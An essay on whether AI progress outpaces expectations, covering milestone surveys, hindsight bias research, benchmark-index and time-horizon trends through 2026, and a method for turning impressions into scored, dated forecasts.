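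Many early arrivals are harder to put down to luck. In Asterisk, Scott Alexander counted eight early arrivals among the 32 milestones for the researchers surveyed in 2022. Calibrated forecasters would see eight or more only about 1 percent of the time. Without the three milestones that AI had already reached when the survey went out, five of 29 came early, and calibrated forecasters would see five or more about 16 percent of the time. Even this is generous to the researchers, because the five arrived within a year and the other 24 still had time to come early.

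But these calculations assume that the milestones arrive independently, yet Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with five at once. If eight of the 32 milestones depended on the same improvement in language models, so that they arrived together or not at all, there would be a 10 percent chance that all eight came early. The chance of eight or more early arrivals would rise from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, while the chance of at least one would fall only slightly, to 93 percent. The researchers clearly misjudged language models, but they may have made something closer to one mistake than eight separate ones.

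### What people remember having expected

Most reports of surprise about AI rely on memory, and psychologists have measured how people misremember their own predictions. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, the students gave a probability for each of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme.

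Once the trips were over, two weeks to several months after the predictions, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to repeat the probabilities they had given. Those who had forgotten were told to write what they would have said at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

About three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The effect seemed to grow with time, from 67 percent of students after two weeks to 84 percent after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 percent remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, which could easily be chance. Judging by the probabilities they remembered, the students had seldom been very surprised.

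This tendency is now called hindsight bias. A later review by Blank and colleagues describes a 1977 follow-up that found the same distortion in memories of factual knowledge. People who learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered being more confident of this than they had been.

If the bias affects memories of AI in the same way, people who remember being surprised by AlphaGo or ChatGPT were probably at least as surprised as they say. We should be more doubtful of those who remember expecting these advances. This supports the view that AI keeps arriving earlier than people expect, and counts against the view that anyone who watched the computing power and money could have foreseen the advances. Once we know that Google put a large team on Go, the result can easily seem obvious.

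However, hindsight bias can't explain every doubtful memory in this argument. Yudkowsky's disputed recollection that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance makes the result look more surprising than the public forecasts did. An unexpected victory makes a better story, so retelling may exaggerate a surprise that hindsight bias would otherwise reduce.

The bias can also cause new surprises. In a passage quoted in *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff wrote in 1982 that people who underestimate how surprising the past was find little reason to change the rules they use to predict events. Someone who wrongly believes they expected ChatGPT will see no need to revise their forecast of what comes next.

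### A disappointment that was on trend

People can also misjudge AI as events unfold. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5 is fixed at 150 points. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record, starting with the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year and gives 150.07 for the day of GPT-5's release, which means it reached 150 about two days earlier.

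One likely reason for the disappointment is that OpenAI had released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was 24 points above the original GPT-4, which people were likely to compare it with because of its name. But it was only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. People who had followed each release saw a small improvement, although the small improvements added up to the usual rate of progress.

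| Record-setting model | Date | Score | Trend | 90 percent range around the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147.4 to 153.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 149.8 to 156.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152.3 to 158.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2 to 164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
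| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By 11 November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 | 164.4 to 174.0 |

By October 2025, the record had risen by only 0.3 points in two months, which someone could have cited as evidence that AI had stalled. Two months later, it was back on the trend line. The first five models in the table are weak evidence that the trend forecasts well, since Epoch used them to draw it. GPT-6 Astra came out after Epoch had collected its data, so its score is a real test of the trend, and it fell well inside the range.

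The index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the earlier rate. Yet Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that progress had become "drastically faster", which was true compared with 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the index began to rise 90 percent faster. But the index shows little sign of a second acceleration between August 2025 and September 2026.

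Claude Fable 5.2 came later and scored 174, above the pre-Astra trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The score is about six points above the trend line, or five months of progress, and at the very edge of the range. Measured from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the rate is 19 points a year instead of 16. One model can't show whether the trend has steepened, but this result makes Amodei's remark look more plausible than it did in September.

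OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched the same month, on 17 November, also disappointed many users. OpenAI said it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback was negative. Users complained that the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what they wanted. That is a real fault, but an index built from benchmarks may hardly reflect it, so users can be right about the fault and still learn little from it about how fast benchmark scores are rising.

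### Other measures of pace

Whether AI progress has sped up depends on the measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives one of the fastest estimates, based on the length of task that a model can complete, which METR calls its time horizon. The horizon at a 50 percent success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year and the slower one by less than four.

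Later estimates are closer to four months per doubling, which still means an eightfold rise each year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cybersecurity tasks.

A steady rise in the index can be consistent with a rapidly growing horizon. A horizon that doubles every four months takes as long to go from one hour to two as it does to go from 16 hours to 32. The later gain is 16 times as large in hours, but the doubling rate is the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore uses the logarithm of the horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. On that scale, Epoch found an acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024, smaller than the one in its index. People may feel that AI is speeding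 up partly because they look at the number of hours gained rather than the doubling rate.

METR has also run out of tasks long enough for its measure, and it considers results above 16 hours unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

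Data from inside AI companies look less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. He looked at the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its agents could complete 80 percent of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

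OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a more hopeful reading of the company's progress. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate doubled from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast, but in May METR had already credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with an 80 percent success rate on software tasks of about three hours. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's research tasks of similar length. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Naam's warning that benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary work.

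Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher's impression of how fast AI is improving could depend heavily on which of these jobs they do.

### Correcting too far

Some people adjust their forecasts too much after being surprised. In March 2023, Metaculus users' median date for weakly general AI was about 27 months away. More than three years later, on 26 July 2026, it was 23 August 2028, still 25 months away. The median date moved later even between August 2025 and July 2026, while the index kept rising at roughly its usual rate.

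Some of this delay may come from the question's rules. According to Asterisk, the system must also explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which the judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A company could have a capable enough model but no reason to arrange such a test. But the forecasters of March 2023 knew the rules, and their central date was still too early.

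*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a more detailed example. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later compared it with what had happened in 2025. They first estimated that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, then raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, events predicted to take a year would take about 18 months, and at 75 percent they would take 16.

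*AI 2027* deserves credit for making forecasts precise enough to grade. It also predicted an extraordinary pace, so progress at three quarters of that pace could still be much faster than most people expected. Whether progress is faster than expected depends on the forecast as well as on AI, so 2025 would have seemed slow to someone who relied on *AI 2027* and fast to someone who relied on the 2022 survey of researchers.

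### Why the goal seems to recede

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, argues that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. Its main example is the self-driving car. Engineers had to keep a car in its lane before they could learn about rubbish blowing across the road. They had to deal with the rubbish before the cars could cover enough miles to meet fire crews and police officers directing traffic. The essayist knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

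Cancer research followed a similar course. A researcher from the 1970s would find many of today's treatments miraculous, but scientists have since learned that cancer is many diseases and tumours can mutate and become resistant to a drug. Cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

On this account, moving the goalposts in AI is often reasonable. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, because the only chess players they knew had it. When programs played well without it, people learned that chess doesn't require it. Likewise, a run of successes may all come from one kind of ability, so it may not predict success at tasks that need another. We wouldn't expect a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments to win the Tour de France as well.

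The essay concludes that estimates based on what AI can already do will always tend to be too optimistic about general AI. It adds that AI may still master particular tasks unexpectedly early, because those tasks may turn out not to need general intelligence. People could therefore be repeatedly surprised by how early AI reaches milestones and still predict AGI too early.

Part of the essay has held up poorly. In 2023 it noted that language models were succeeding at tasks a person could finish in a few minutes, without much background knowledge or revision, and it warned against assuming that they would soon manage longer work. Three years later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. But the essay would still lead us to expect the wide differences between kinds of research work, because these became visible only once agents could attempt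 the work.

The argument also covers only cases where a goal turns out to need more than researchers thought. Sometimes it needs less, as with chess. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2061 to 2042 between 2016 and 2024, even though eight more years of work could have revealed new difficulties. And unless someone specifies the goal in advance, no result can refute the claim that more remains to be done.

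### From an impression to a forecast

In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He summarised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction to the recent run of AI proofs as an expletive repeated four times. In a written forecast from 2022, researchers had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2037.

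A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz discussed official warnings about advances in breaking encryption and told readers that AI would gain new abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". He is very likely right, but his prediction has no date, and almost any new ability would confirm it.

To turn an impression into a forecast, a person has to name something measurable and a date. The index will do as an example. Suppose three people all agree in November 2026, after Fable 5.2's score of 174, that AI is moving faster than expected. They are asked for the highest score a year later:

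| What they think Fable 5.2 means | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|
| It was a lucky early jump, and the record will return to the old line | 182 |
| It was a lasting gain, but the rate is still 14 points a year | 188 |
| The rate has risen to the 19 points a year seen since GPT-5 | 193 |

Although they shared an impression, they disagreed by 11 points, or more than nine months of progress at the old rate. The choice of measure matters too. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, and has published its own models' improvement on it. Perplexity may be a good way to follow the training of new models, but it would not establish whether lawyers can rely on them.

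The forecast also needs a probability, because otherwise a single hit or miss counts for too much. One common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to a score above 188 gets a penalty of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way. Lower totals are better, and over many unrelated questions they separate good judgement from luck.

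A good total still means little if extending the trend would have done as well. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear evidence that even the participants' combined forecasts beat trend extrapolation. Someone who feels that AI is speeding up should therefore write down two probabilities for each question, their own and the one implied by the past trend. Their impression adds something only where the two differ. They then need a reason for the difference, such as a planned increase in spending or a new training method, and the later scores will show whether that reason was good.
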